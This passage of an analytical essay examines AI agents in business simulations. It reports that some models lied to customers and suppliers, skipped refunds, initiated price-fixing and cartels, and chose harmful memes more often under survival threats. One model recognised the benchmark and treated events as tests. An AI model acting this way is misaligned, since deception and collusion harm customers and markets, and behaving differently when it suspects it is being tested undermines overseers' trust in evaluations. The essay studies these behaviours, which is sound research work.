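An agent can do very well without such lies, as GPT-6 Astra did. But its lead over GPT-6 Sol isn't evidence that honesty is more profitable, because Astra is also the more expensive model. Fees for a simulated year were $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, which reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

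Dishonesty did not guarantee success either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting and finished last in an arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, where it was the only model to initiate price-fixing. In other business simulations it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

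The models also differ in other ways, such as how well they bargain, plan and remember, so ranking them by balance cannot isolate the effect of honesty. A better test would run the same model many times, with and without an instruction to tell the truth. If buyers kept whichever agent earned the most, they would probably select for all these abilities together, much as Blume and Easley's market rewarded patience as well as accuracy.

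By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. The balance alone does not show whether Carbon reached first place without lying, as Astra had, or by methods closer to Sol's.

### Agents that fear for their survival

An agent that expects to run out of money might take risks or harm people to recover. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tests a version of this worry with ten models that choose internet memes to earn money. Across 98 cases, each model made its choices under an ordinary description of the task and under one that put its economic survival at stake. Every model chose harmful memes more often when its survival was at stake. The average increase was 14.83 percentage points.

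The models mostly understood what event each meme was about and who it was for, so misunderstanding does not explain these choices. According to *MemeEconomy*, agents believe that edgy content pays, and the pressure leads them to act on that belief. The more advanced models also mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning under pressure. When models judged the same memes separately, they called them harmful 88% of the time.

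The pressure here came from the wording of the task, so the result shows how agents respond to the threat of a loss, but not what they would learn from a series of real losses. It also makes it less likely that hardship alone improves an agent's conduct. If a business is failing because its agent is gullible, the agent may need to be more careful, but threatening to close the business could make the agent more harmful instead.

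Competition for profit does not always lead to misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026) reports none in a simulated coffee market where agents running roasting companies had only to maximise their net income. No agent traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. That leaves open whether the agents would have refused to collude if a rival had proposed it, as Opus 5.5 did about thirty times.

### What the simulations leave out

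Vending-Bench tells an agent that only its balance counts. An agent that then refuses a refund may just be doing what it thinks its employer wants, rather than acting on a settled preference for cheating customers. CoffeeBench went further in a second set of trials. It set a revenue target higher than any model had reached, told the agent it would be replaced if it missed the target, and left the method entirely up to the agent. A human manager might also read those instructions as permission to cut corners.

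Andon Labs tries not to push models into misconduct. In a talk listed by AI Engineer (2026), which organises a conference for software developers, it recommended making simulations realistic and creating incentives without forcing the model into any particular behaviour. But judging an agent by a single score gives it a strong hint about what the designers want. The results are therefore better evidence of how an agent pursues profit when told to than of what it would choose to pursue.

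Many agents also suspect that the business is not real, which can encourage misconduct or deter it. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes used a similar excuse for price-fixing, but at other times it avoided misconduct because the simulation might include a punishment. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered from a paper how its designers had modelled demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its low score.

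Law and reputation also constrain agents less in the simulation than they would in an ordinary market. Agents in the arena can report misconduct to a management address, but every report gets the same noncommittal automatic reply, and nobody intervenes. TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later moved towards a similar arrangement anyway. A real company that did this in San Francisco could face prosecution, angry customers and suppliers who warned one another about it.

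In Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and its boss were ready to agree. The boss cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The agents changed course because they learned a fact, so their willingness to obey the law, if that is what it was, must have been there already.

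Success in the Vending-Bench simulation may not carry over to real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents devise their own companies and compete to make the most real-world profit. In early December 2026, all 15 companies on display were losing money. They had made 12 sales in total, and their losses ranged from $18 to $503. Vending-Bench gives an agent a product that people already want and a machine on a busy street, whereas these agents had to find their own customers. An honest agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose money in the real world if its business idea is bad.

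### Penalties for incoherence and penalties for harm

The fruit trader is penalized for incoherence because it pays for a series of trades that return it to the fruit it started with, which leaves it worse off by its own standards. An agent that consistently prefers more money to less, and lies to get it, faces no such penalty.

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before an agent can be penalized for it. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent runs vending machines, and the designers fine it for selling expired goods. Suppose it has 50 expired sandwiches that would sell for $4 each. If the fine is $10 per sale, it will throw them away, but if the fine is only $3, an agent that cares only about its score will sell them all and keep $50 after fines. The designers could also have fined it for giving food to the hungry, and the same agent would have stopped doing that.

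Such penalties can protect people without improving the agent's values. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal to collude, writing that the plan was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Written reasons are imperfect evidence of what caused a choice, but if these reasons did cause the two models' decisions, removing the rule would probably change Opus 4.8's decision and not Sonnet 4.5's.

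Penalties also work only on conduct that someone can detect. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and organised cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. The evidence is thin, since Fable 5 gave ethical grounds for its refusals and may have learned a specific rule against fraud. If Andon Labs is right, though, stricter enforcement against visible offences would not stop hidden ones.

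Reputation falls between a natural loss and a deliberate punishment. A supplier can stop dealing with a customer who lied without any rule telling it to. But the supplier must discover the lie, remember it and have other customers to sell to. It will also mainly punish conduct that harms suppliers. Two firms could build excellent reputations with each other by always keeping their promises, while fixing the price that everyone else pays.

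People can also change an agent's conduct by telling it what not to do. TechRepublic reports that, in a benchmark for AI managers, a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Such an instruction takes effect before anyone has lost anything, and it relies on the agent already being willing to follow instructions. Phase two of Project Vend improved similarly, through new procedures that people wrote after looking at the accounts.

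Training could make such lessons last longer. Anthropic suggested that developers might one day train models for business by rewarding sound decisions and discouraging sales of heavy metals at a loss. The effect would depend on what they rewarded. If they rewarded only the final bank balance, refunding a cheated customer would lower the reward as much as losing the same sum on a tungsten cube, unless the refund brought the customer back.
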